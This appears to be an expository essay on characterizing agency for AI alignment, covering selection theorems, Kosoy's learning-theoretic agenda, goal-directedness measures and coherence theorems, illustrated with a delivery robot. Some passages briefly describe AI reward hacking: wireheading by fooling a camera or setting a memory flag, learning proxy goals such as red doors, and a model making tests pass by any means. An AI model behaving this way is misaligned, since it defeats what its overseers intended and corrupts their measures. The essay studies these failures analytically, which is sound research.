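# Characterizing agency before alignment: selection theorems and learning-theoretic measures of agency

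## What it means to say what an agent is

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually in pursuit of some goal. The word covers thermostats, chess programs, animals and people, and more recently language models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. Some alignment theorists think researchers must know what kind of thing an agent is before they can solve this problem or find a dangerous goal inside a trained network. These theorists have mostly studied the question mathematically, using terms from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

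### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot can take a parcel from its depot by one of two routes. The bridge is quicker, but some days it is closed, and a robot that tries it then has to turn back and arrives late. The road is slower but always open. Before the robot sets off, a traffic service reports that the bridge is "clear" or "blocked", and the report is right four times in five.

The two routes are the robot's *actions*, and the report is its *observation*. The *environment* is everything outside the robot that determines what it observes and what its actions lead to. Here there are two possible environments, one with the bridge open and one with it closed. A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history of actions and observations. Because the robot receives one report and makes one choice, the histories are very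 short, and only four policies pick a definite route for each report. Tossing a coin to choose the route, whatever the report, is also a policy.

Ranking the policies also requires a prior and a utility function. A *prior* gives the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible environments before it has observed anything, such as 0.7 for an open bridge and 0.3 for a closed one. A *utility function* assigns each outcome or history a number, higher for what the agent prefers, such as 10 for arriving over the bridge, 6 for arriving by road and 0 for turning back and arriving late. Doubling all three numbers, or adding 5 to each, would not change any choice. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Without a report, the bridge has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the road has 6, so the bridge is the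 better choice.

The report can overturn this. A "blocked" report arrives with the bridge open 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the time and with it closed 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the time. After "blocked", then, the probability of an open bridge is 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37, and the bridge is worth only 3.7. After "clear" the same sum gives about 0.90, and the bridge is worth 9.0. Averaging over both reports gives each policy a value:

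| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Bridge after "clear", road after "blocked" | 7.88 |
| Always the bridge | 7.00 |
| Always the road | 6.00 |
| Road after "clear", bridge after "blocked" | 5.12 |

An expected-utility maximizer follows the policy in the top row, but a machine could be built to follow that policy in more than one way. An engineer could store the prior and the payoffs in the robot and have it redo the sum every morning. Or the engineer could do the sum once and install a table with two entries. Both robots would show the same *behaviour*, so nobody watching them could tell them apart. They would differ in *structure*, meaning the parts inside and how those parts work together.

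The two robots would behave differently if the road got slower and both were told that its payoff had dropped to 3. The calculating robot would now take the bridge even after "blocked", since 3.7 is more than 3. The robot with the table would act as before. This news is another observation, so the robots have different policies over the larger set of histories that includes it, and a bigger table could copy the calculating robot on those histories too.

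### The type signature of an agent

In programming, a function's "type signature" states what kind of thing goes in and what kind comes out. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same signature, because each takes a number and returns a number. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, applied the term to agents and divided it into three questions. The representation question is what the agent's parts are, and what mathematical object or data structure describes each. The interface question is what passes between the parts, and between them and the world. The embedding question is how the underlying physical system or network implements the parts.

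These questions are easy to answer for the calculating robot because someone designed it with explicit parts. It has a probability distribution over two states of the bridge, a utility function over three outcomes, and a procedure that compares expected utilities. The robot uses the report to update the distribution, and the procedure takes the revised probabilities and the utilities and sends a route to the motors. The engineer can show how the parts are embedded by pointing to the memory addresses that hold 0.7 and 10.

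The other robot has one part, a table from reports to routes. An observer may describe it as maximizing expected utility with the same prior and payoffs, and this will predict its behavior at the depot perfectly, but the robot doesn't contain those numbers. Wentworth points out that coherence theorems, the best-known results about rational choice, give an embedding only in the sense that the system acts as a maximizer would, wherever its parts may be. For a trained neural network, all three questions are open because nobody wrote down the answers beforehand.

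A machine with a bad signature can fail even if it is otherwise competent. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a beginner's guide to Wentworth's post, describes a floor-cleaning robot that prefers a polished floor when the floor is bare and a bare floor when it is polished, so it applies and strips polish forever. The robot also represents the world as its current camera image, so a photograph held up to the lens makes it behave as if it were in another room. Another robot repeats "pick up mop" without moving because it outputs English sentences instead of motor commands.

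The guide attributed the polishing loop to a goal component that takes the current state of the room as its input, but one reader replied that a well-behaved robot's goal probably takes the same input. The two goals differ in their output. The well-behaved robot's goal assigns each room state a number, which the robot acts to raise, whereas the looping robot's goal may assign each state a preferred next state. Following preferred next states can bring the robot back to a state it has already left, which can't happen if every step raises the number.

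### What goes into a goal

The delivery robot's utility function took three listed outcomes as input, but theorists do not agree on which inputs to use. Wentworth observes that coherence theorems define utility over the outcomes of bets specified in advance, while AI researchers often define it over states of the world or whole trajectories of states. He adds that human goals seem to be about variables in people's own models of the world. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws a boundary between agent and environment and lists four things a utility function could depend on: states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states, and its actions.

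These choices matter once the robot is clever enough to find unintended ways to raise its utility. If utility depends on the state of the world, and is high when the parcel is at the right door, the robot has to deliver the parcel to score well. If utility depends on the whole history, the same delivery can score differently according to whether the robot cut through a playground. If it depends on observations, the robot can score just as well by taping a photograph of a delivered parcel over its camera. If it depends on internal states, the robot need only set the memory flag that records a completed job. Alignment researchers call these last two forms of tampering "wireheading", after the idea of an animal with a wire to its brain's reward centre. If utility depends on actions alone, the robot can score well by performing its drop-off movement anywhere.

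Watching a system seldom reveals which of these it has. A robot that hasn't discovered it can fool its camera will act the same whether its utility depends on the parcel or on the picture. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* suggests guessing whichever type explains the behavior most simply. Its example is Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. A utility function over observations can reproduce her refusal only with a special clause that makes the observation of entering the simulator intensely bad, which a utility function over the world doesn't need. The method can't distinguish between types for a device as simple as a thermostat. The thermostat's readings correspond one to one with its internal states, so describing it as aiming at a certain reading is exactly as simple as describing it as aiming at a certain internal state.

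Goals about variables in the agent's own model are the hardest case. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* considers such goals when the variables are *latent*, meaning that the agent infers them and never observes them directly. People care whether strangers they will never meet are happy, and whether a friend who vanished ten years ago is living well, though they may never get evidence about either. Such values cannot be a function of what people see. They also don't seem to be a function of the complete physical state of the world, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Some of the variables may correspond to nothing in the world, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. An AI system meant to serve such goals needs some account of what the variables refer to in the world.

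### Three questions in one word

In ordinary technical use, "agency" covers several properties at once. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses it for persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes, with limited resources, in an incompletely specified environment that includes people. This describes today's AI agents fairly well and may be precise enough for engineers. It is less useful for alignment because it combines three questions: whether a system's behaviour is goal-directed, what the goal is, and what internal parts produce the behaviour. Answering one of these does not necessarily answer the others.

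In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score for how far a system is optimizing a goal, which they distinguish from the question of which goal it is optimizing. In their example, a mouse can run towards a piece of cheese or away from it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0 with respect to the cheese, one that runs towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always runs towards it scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 because its behaviour is equally systematic, so the score alone does not show whether a mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

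Knowing an agent's goal, in turn, does not determine its internal parts. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize a known health score and has learned their effects perfectly in its training population. It must then treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper gives two internal models the AI could have, which agree on everything observable in training. With blood pressure fixed, the treatments' average scores are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. AIs with different models would therefore prescribe different treatments to these patients, but observing their behaviour in training could not reveal which model each one had.

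Behaviour can also understate how goal-directed a system is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate to a goal square in small grid worlds, and trained separate classifiers to decode a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map and not from the lack of a goal. But it is still unclear whether the model uses this map to choose its moves. Over all moves, the model's choices matched the real grid somewhat better than the decoded map, and editing the activations changed those choices only when the team edited all layers at once.

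### Ideal agents and existing ones

A "theory of agents" can mean a theory of how an agent *should* choose, or a theory of which real systems are agents and what they are like. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* Wentworth notes that the two call for different kinds of theorem. Someone designing a good agent needs to show that at least one design has the desired properties, while someone describing existing agents needs to show that *every* system meeting some realistic condition has a certain form. Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements with finite computing power. It was a large step for designing agents, but it gives almost no help in describing bacteria or cats, which presumably don't do anything like it.

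The definition of the standard ideal agent uses *description complexity*, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. An object's description complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low description complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record itself.

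AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of ideal agency, starts from a prior that gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, updates it on observations by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected utility. It does the robot's calculation over every computable environment, and no computer can run it. AIXI is also separate from the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is a physical part of its environment, is too small to hold a full model of it, and has to reason about itself as another object made of parts.

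According to *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, the strongest descriptive theory would let a researcher take the weights of a neural network, or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and read off its goals and world model, if it has any. The post argues that this is probably a different problem from the designer's, rather than a harder version that covers all agents instead of one. In its example, building a perfect chess program is a different job from summarizing how an arbitrary program plays, and a person could attempt the summary without knowing the rules.

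Some researchers combine the two kinds of theory. The research group Dovetail, on its page *Agent*, lists the parts it expects an agent to have: a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning, that uses the world model and values to choose actions. Dovetail does not expect these parts to be cleanly separated in real systems. The group finds it easiest to define an ideal agent first and then treat actual agents as being some distance from that ideal.

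### Four research programmes

Wentworth's *selection theorems* programme is descriptive. A selection theorem is a result about which agent type signatures a selection process favours in a broad class of environments. Selection processes include evolution, machine-learning training and market competition.

In the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy starts from AIXI and tries to repair it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) states the aim as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents and lists "descriptive agent theory" as one of five key problems. Kosoy's formula for scoring a policy's goal-directedness falls under that problem.

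*Singular learning theory* is the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Alignment researchers use it to study how structure forms during training, whether or not the trained model is an agent.

The *natural abstractions* programme, also Wentworth's, starts from concepts. Its hypothesis is that very different minds studying the same world will arrive at many of the same high-level variables. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of "tree". Even an alien with a quite different model of the world could notice that the pattern recurs across the Earth and that examining one tree gives information about the others.

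## The argument that agency must be understood first

Of these four programmes, selection theorems and the learning-theoretic agenda put agency first. Their supporters have no standard statement of why. In *Why do we care about agency for alignment* (2023), a forum user who knew of no canonical list of reasons asked other people to supply some. But Wentworth and Kosoy argue along similar lines, and their case comes down to four premises:

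1. The gravest risks from AI come from systems that pursue goals.
2. Nobody can specify a goal, teach it to a machine or detect it inside one without knowing what kind of thing a goal is.
3. The process that selects a system, such as evolution or training, determines what kind of goal it has. The designer's wishes do not.
4. Theorists can work out what that kind is before anyone builds the systems that matter.

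### Wentworth's two bottlenecks

Alignment researchers often split the problem in two. *Outer alignment* means choosing a training objective that captures what people want. *Inner alignment* means making sure the trained system pursues that objective and not a different goal it picked up during training. Outer alignment fails if a company rewards its delivery robot only for speed and the robot learns to cut through a playground. Inner alignment fails if the company rewards the robot for reaching the right door, but every right door in training happens to be red and the robot learns to seek red doors.

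When Wentworth proposed selection theorems in 2021, he expected good enough ones to solve most of the hardest parts of alignment. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked how they would do this. Shah could imagine a theorem showing that AI systems turn out aligned by default, but didn't see how a theorem would lead to a solution if they don't.

Wentworth's answer on outer alignment concerned "ambitious value learning", the project of building an AI that learns human values and then optimizes for them. Shah's own series of posts had concluded that the project needs further assumptions about people. Wentworth thought that some standard assumptions were wrong, such as that people have utility functions, and that selection theorems could supply better ones. Humans evolved, so a theorem about what evolution selects for would narrow down the forms that human values can take. He wrote that without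 such a theorem, researchers don't know what kind of thing they are trying to align AI with, and he considered this the main bottleneck in outer alignment. For inner alignment, he thought the main bottleneck was that nobody knows what kind of thing to look for inside a trained network. Selection theorems could describe which training pressures produce agents and what to search for in the weights.

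In the same discussion, Wentworth ranked understanding humans as agents as the more important of the two uses, ahead of predicting the agents that training produces by accident. He said the order depends on how hard inner alignment is compared with outer, and on how people reach general AI. His case for understanding humans as agents would hold even if advanced AI turned out not to be an agent at all.

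### Kosoy's dilemma

Kosoy studies agents because both the AI risks she wants to address and the solution she has in mind involve them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she explains that these risks come from AIs that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan for goals people don't share. Her solution also needs an AI that models and plans, in this case to protect humanity from unaligned AIs.

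People often ask her why some sub-problem in her agenda matters for alignment, and her general answer is a dilemma about any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands. An AI that lacks this aspect is probably not capable enough to protect humanity. An AI that has it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers who don't account for a significant phenomenon will probably miss.

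One such aspect is the ability to care about things one doesn't observe, such as how many people have malaria. AIXI lacks this ability because its utility depends only on its observations. An AI like that would make a poor guardian because it could resort to wireheading. An AI with the ability would care about something in the world, but designers who didn't understand how its goals connect to the world couldn't ensure that it cared about malaria.

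The dilemma depends on two assumptions. The first is that the plan is for a powerful AI to protect everyone from other AIs, since only then does a weak AI count as a failure. If governments could stop people building dangerous agents, a useful AI that lacked some aspect of agency might be what they wanted. The second is that designers who fail to build the agent they intend can't try again. People bred dogs for thousands of years with no theory of canine motivation and got animals that mostly suit them, because they could breed from the ones that did. Kosoy's inference is much more convincing for a system so powerful that its designers couldn't recover from their first serious mistake.

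### Whether dangerous AI will be an agent

The best-known model of advanced AI without agents is Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems each perform a bounded task and together do whatever a general AI could. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of the arguments about existential risk, uses Drexler's model to argue that advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power by default, though there may be pressures in that direction. It also suggests that "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain power and resources, may hold only weakly for the goals AI systems are likely to have.

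A reviewer who writes as DragonGod made a related objection to Wentworth's post, despite calling selection theorems the most promising approach of their type. DragonGod doubted that "agent" is the right category. A base language model, which has learned only to predict the next word of a text, is powerful but doesn't fit the usual idea of an agent. One can describe any physical system as an agent, even a calculator, but that description doesn't help predict what the calculator will do. If the first general AIs came mainly from training on prediction, theorems about agents might not apply to them. DragonGod proposed theorems about "artifacts" instead, meaning anything an optimization process produces, such as a brain, a trained network or a sorting program.

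In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) gives a criterion for deciding such cases based on how a system learned. In supervised learning, engineers show a network an input and correct its output using the right answer. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to label photographs this way, and its label for one picture did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the right answer, and its actions affect what it sees next. DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, had to learn that some moves are worth making only because of the situations they lead to.

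DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose picking up a key earns nothing, while opening a door with it earns 10 and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate in full. The first time it opens the door, the estimate for opening rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 9, although that action has never earned a reward.

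Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and makes it the test of agency. An agent's outputs must come from a learning process that accounts for how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode. DQN passes this test. AlexNet fails it, and so do language models trained only to predict text, whose predictions during training never affect their later inputs. Butlin notes that to pass, these models would need training in which their outputs affect their later inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences of outputs.

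AI companies now train their models in this way. A model learning to program might run its code, read the error message, edit the file and run it again, and receive a reward if the finished program passes its tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and notes that tasks with checkable answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, concludes that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Companies also use the models as agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents completed an estimated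 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March.

So DragonGod's example is out of date. Prediction is still the first stage of training, but the systems people worry about have been through a second stage that meets Butlin's conditions. This doesn't show that they are the agents Kosoy fears, because Butlin's criterion is minimal and explicitly does not require a system to have a goal in mind. A model probably needs some planning to finish a research task of several hours, but its goal might last no longer than the task.

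The criterion also depends on a system's history in a way that matters little for safety. A network trained by supervised learning to copy everything DQN does would not be an agent on Butlin's view. But an accurate copy of a dangerous agent would still be dangerous, which somewhat supports DragonGod's wish for a wider category.

### Finding a goal without a theory of goals

Always taking the road was a poor policy for the delivery robot given its payoffs, but it is optimal for a robot whose utility is 1 for taking the road and 0 for anything else. Kosoy notes that the same is true of any policy, because one can always write down a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. Anyone who wants to infer a goal from behaviour therefore first needs some view of which utility functions an agent could have. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from this kind of reasoning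 that behaviour alone essentially can't reveal a utility function, but Kosoy thinks it can, given the right definition.

Language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to plan, remember and act, may offer a way round this. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini point out that people specify such an agent's goals in ordinary language and that the agent stores them in a form people can read. People can therefore find out what the agent is trying to do by reading its stored goals.

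That works if the file is the only place where the agent has goals, but the language model that reads the file may also have goals from its training. If reinforcement learning has given the model a tendency to make tests pass by any means, nobody can discover that by reading "write a correct program" in the file. This is Wentworth's inner alignment problem again, this time inside the language model. People do give each other goals in plain words without any theory, but they are the same kind of agent, and nobody knows how far that is true of a person and a neural network.

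Butlin's criterion is a better counterexample, at least for detection. An engineer who knows how a system was trained can use the criterion to decide whether the system is an agent without knowing how its weights encode goals. The engineer would still not know what the goal is, since a system trained on reward may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with reward in training, like the red doors.

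### Who decides what form a goal takes

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Wentworth's post, questioned whether there is one right answer about an agent's type signature. On one occasion he might want to model people's beliefs as sentences they accept, and on another as probabilities, and he asked what would stop him. One researcher might want a function that ranks a person's possible actions, while another wants a utility function together with a world model and a statement of where the function is valid. Steiner didn't see how a selection theorem would settle their disagreement.

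Wentworth replied that both researchers would do best to start from the form the theorems suggest and compute what they want from it. The first could derive a ranking, and the second could derive an approximate utility function and work out where the approximation fails. Steiner still expected people to choose the interface by what they need to do with it, such as compare two models' ratings of the same possible future.

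Wentworth objected that a system's internal structure may not fit the interface its designer wants. His example was a designer who wants a single estimate with a margin of error from a model whose probabilities have two separate peaks. Suppose the delivery robot takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, with equal probability. The interface will report about 40 minutes, although the trip never takes 40 minutes. Steiner accepted a version of this point. If a programmer labels some of a network's parameters "world model" and others "preferences", then trains the whole network only to reduce error, the contents may not match the labels. But Steiner wanted to fix this with a better method of inference, one that balances a model's complexity against its errors differently, rather than with a theory of agents.

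Wentworth's example doesn't fully support the third premise. It shows that some descriptions of a system can be misleading, not that only one fits. A list of the two arrival times and a full probability distribution would both be accurate, and a designer could reasonably choose between them based on what the customer needs. Designers also choose the selection process, including what to reward and which data to train on, so their wishes affect what kind of goal a system ends up with, even if they can't dictate it.

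This gives some support to Shah, who was more excited about studying particular ways general AI might be developed than about studying abstract models of agents. If the form of a goal depends on the details of training, it makes sense to study the training methods that companies are likely to use. Still, Shah found it plausible that selection theorems would give a better picture of agency, and he thought the work more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed.

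Wentworth explains in *The Plan* (2021) why he prefers the general theory. His example is modularity, the tendency of evolved and trained systems to divide into fairly separate parts. A researcher could train many networks, measure how modular each one is and fit a curve. The curve would probably work well until somebody built a system outside the range of the data, as engineers often do. An explanation of *why* modularity appears could still apply to the new system. The choice between Shah and Wentworth therefore depends on how much AI will change before it becomes dangerous, and on how long that will take.

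### Whether the theory can arrive in time

DragonGod uses a result about sorting as the model for a theory that comes before the systems it describes. Five items can be in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so six comparisons can tell apart at most 2⁶ = 64 orders. Any program that sorts five items by comparing pairs must therefore sometimes make at least seven comparisons. For n items, it must sometimes make at least log₂(n!) comparisons, where n! is the number of possible orders. This bound grows roughly in proportion to n log n. It holds on any computer and for any such program, including those nobody has written yet. DragonGod hopes that selection theorems will give equally general results about the safety properties of AI, whatever the architecture.

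The sorting result doesn't apply to programs that sort numbers by looking at their digits, because those programs don't compare pairs. Similarly, a theorem about agents would not cover a system outside its definition of an agent, and theorists of agency have found defining an agent the hardest part.

The hope of doing this work early predates Wentworth's post. In its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pioneered mathematical work on alignment, argued that designing an aligned smarter-than-human system has theoretical prerequisites that designing a misaligned one does not, and that researchers could start on them even if such systems were decades away. If MIRI was right about the prerequisites, misaligned systems will tend to come first unless theorists get a long head start.

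In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time. His median estimate was that general AI was 10 to 15 years away, and he expected research on agency to have a workable paradigm within about five years. Two years later Thomas Kwa commented on the selection theorems post that he had seen little research on such theorems, and wondered whether they were too hard for the field at the time. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would arrive in time, with most of the work still to do.

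Many forecasts have since become much shorter. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. It also reports that even in the AI safety community, most people think the most extreme risks are a few years away, and that outsiders dispute many of the premises. One of the main pieces of new evidence is a METR report that AI development at Anthropic has become very roughly twice as fast, mostly with the help of AI, though Anthropic redacted the most important data. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development.

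In *The Plan*, Wentworth said he would change strategy substantially only when general AI was 18 to 24 months away, and would then build the best thing he could with the understanding he had. By Mowshowitz's forecast, that point has come. The slower forecasts still leave some years for theory, though hardly the decade or more that Wentworth's median allowed.

AI could speed up this work, but perhaps not the part that is delaying it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.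 Proving a selection theorem is a checkable task once somebody has stated the theorem, but deciding which definition of an agent it should use is much more like the tasks on which the models did badly.

### Three meanings of "before"

People who say that agency must be understood before alignment can mean different things. They may mean that nobody can properly state the alignment problem without understanding agency. They may mean that someone might build an aligned AI without a theory of agency, but nobody would have good reason to trust it. Or they may mean that researchers should work on agency first.

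Wentworth's bottlenecks are claims of logical priority. If nobody knows what kind of thing human values are, "align the AI with human values" is not yet a definite task. *The Plan* therefore puts resolving confusions about agency first and ambitious value learning second. Within the first step, work on abstraction comes before selection theorems. Wentworth argues for this order on the grounds that trial and error only works for people who can recognize an improvement. Engineers who kept extending the range of gliders would never reach the moon, and he thinks optimizing today's stand-in measures of alignment would fail in the same way. But he was willing to build something from partial understanding if time ran out, so he can't have thought a complete theory strictly necessary.

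Kosoy's dilemma sounds like a claim of logical priority too, but both halves are qualified with "probably", which leaves room for an aligned AI that nobody fully understands. Her other arguments in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concern how confident we can be that an AI is aligned. In cryptography, a proof that a protocol is secure reduces the question to whether the proof's assumptions hold, although it can't prevent user mistakes such as choosing a birthday as a password. She wants proofs of the same kind for alignment. She also argues that experiments without a theory provide little evidence about new domains, larger scales or different architectures. This is a reason to have the theory before relying on a powerful AI, but not to postpone experiments until the theory is finished, and she considers the combination of theory and experiment extremely powerful.

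MIRI writes of prerequisites, which supports logical priority. It also thinks the work could begin decades ahead, which supports scheduling it early. DragonGod's hope for guarantees that hold at any scale is about confidence, but DragonGod would put a theory of optimization first, with agents as one case. Steiner rejects logical priority, since he would choose an interface by its use and then look for a model to fit it. Shah's preference concerns only the schedule. Butlin takes no position, because his paper is about which systems are agents, not how to make them safe.

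The history behind Kosoy's and Wentworth's analogies suggests that theory does not have to come before engineering. Kosoy compares having a theory of agents to knowing concepts such as heat and entropy when designing an engine, but steam engines had pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. Wentworth hopes to build a device that measures abstractions as a thermometer measures temperature, and people used thermometers long before they had thermodynamics. He accepts that engineering can drive theory, and mentions that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. But the engineers in these cases could survive their failures and try again, and Kosoy and Wentworth doubt that this will be possible with a powerful AI.

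## What coherence arguments show about selected agents

Coherence theorems come from economics and statistics and predate AI alignment. A *coherence argument* uses one of these theorems to conclude that an agent accepts avoidable losses unless it chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would. If selection removes agents that accept such losses, the survivors should all look like expected-utility maximizers. The mathematics is sound, but people disagree about how much we can learn from it about evolved animals or trained networks.

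### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof of the central theorem in 1947. It concerns *lotteries*, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The delivery robot faces a lottery when it takes the bridge without a report. The theorem starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses to test language models:

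- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers L to M, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

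An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that it prefers L to M whenever

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) > q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, and the p's and q's are their probabilities under L and M. The agent's preferences determine u except for its zero point and scale.

Continuity also lets us measure u. We set the robot's utility at 0 for arriving late and 10 for arriving over the bridge. We then offer it a choice between the road for certain and a gamble on the other two outcomes, and adjust the gamble's odds until the robot is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the chance of the bridge is 0.6, the road has utility 6.

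People often violate the independence axiom. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires 0.11u($1m) to be greater than 0.10u($5m) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function allows both.

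Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's theorem derives them as well, from an agent's preferences among acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem starts from how well a decision rule does in each possible environment. One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Wald proved, roughly, that a rule is optimal for some prior if no other rule dominates it.

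The delivery robot's four policies show how this works. Their average payoffs depend on whether the bridge is open:

| Policy | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Best if the chance of an open bridge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge after "clear", road after "blocked" | 9.2 | 4.8 | between 0.27 and 0.86 |
| Always the bridge | 10 | 0 | above 0.86 |
| Always the road | 6 | 6 | below 0.27 |
| Road after "clear", bridge after "blocked" | 6.8 | 1.2 | never |

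The top policy beats the bottom one in both environments, so the bottom one is wrong whatever the robot believes. Every policy except the bottom one is best under some prior. An observer who knows the robot's payoffs and sees it always take the bridge can infer that it acts as if the bridge were at least 86% likely to be open.

### The money pump

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the four conditions without explaining why an agent should satisfy them. The usual reason is that an agent that violates them can lose money and get nothing in return.

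Suppose a robot prefers charging bay A to bay B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to move to a bay it prefers. It starts in bay A with £100, then pays £1 to move to C, £1 to move from C to B, and £1 to move from B back to A. It now has £97, and after 33 rounds it has £1 left. No utility function can represent these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). The floor-cleaning robot that polishes and strips the same floor forever is in a similar loop, but uses up polish instead of money.

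This shows that a cycle of preferences *can* be costly. To conclude that selection will remove it, one has to assume more:

- The agent needs the lost resource for whatever selection rewards. The fees don't matter to a robot whose makers judge it only on punctuality.
- The costly trades actually come up. If nobody offers bay A to a robot in bay B, the cycle costs this robot £2 in total.
- The agent's preferences stay the same over time and don't depend on how it reached its present position. A robot that remembers its first two moves might refuse the third.
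- The agent can compare every pair of options.
- Selection can reach a coherent alternative, and the alternative is worth its cost in computation or brain tissue.

In a review of Wentworth's post on selection theorems, DragonGod says the assumptions of fixed preferences, indifference to the path taken and completeness don't fit people or financial markets. Wentworth largely agrees, and says the theorems fail to describe humans because of their implicit assumptions. He still expects the same style of argument to work with better assumptions.

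### What the theorems assume and what they derive

The theorems differ in how much of an agent's type signature they take for granted:

| Theorem | Takes as given | Derives |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Outcomes, their probabilities, preferences among lotteries | A utility function |
| Savage | States of the world, consequences, preferences among acts | A utility function and probabilities |
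| Complete class | Possible environments, the payoff of each result | A prior |

So the theorems derive part of the representation but assume almost all of the interfaces. They assume that the agent interacts with its environment only through bets that someone has specified for it. Savage's theorem even requires that if an agent can choose either of two acts, it can also choose to do the first in some states of the world and the second in all others. Charlie Steiner objected that people don't work that way, because their psychology limits which actions they consider.

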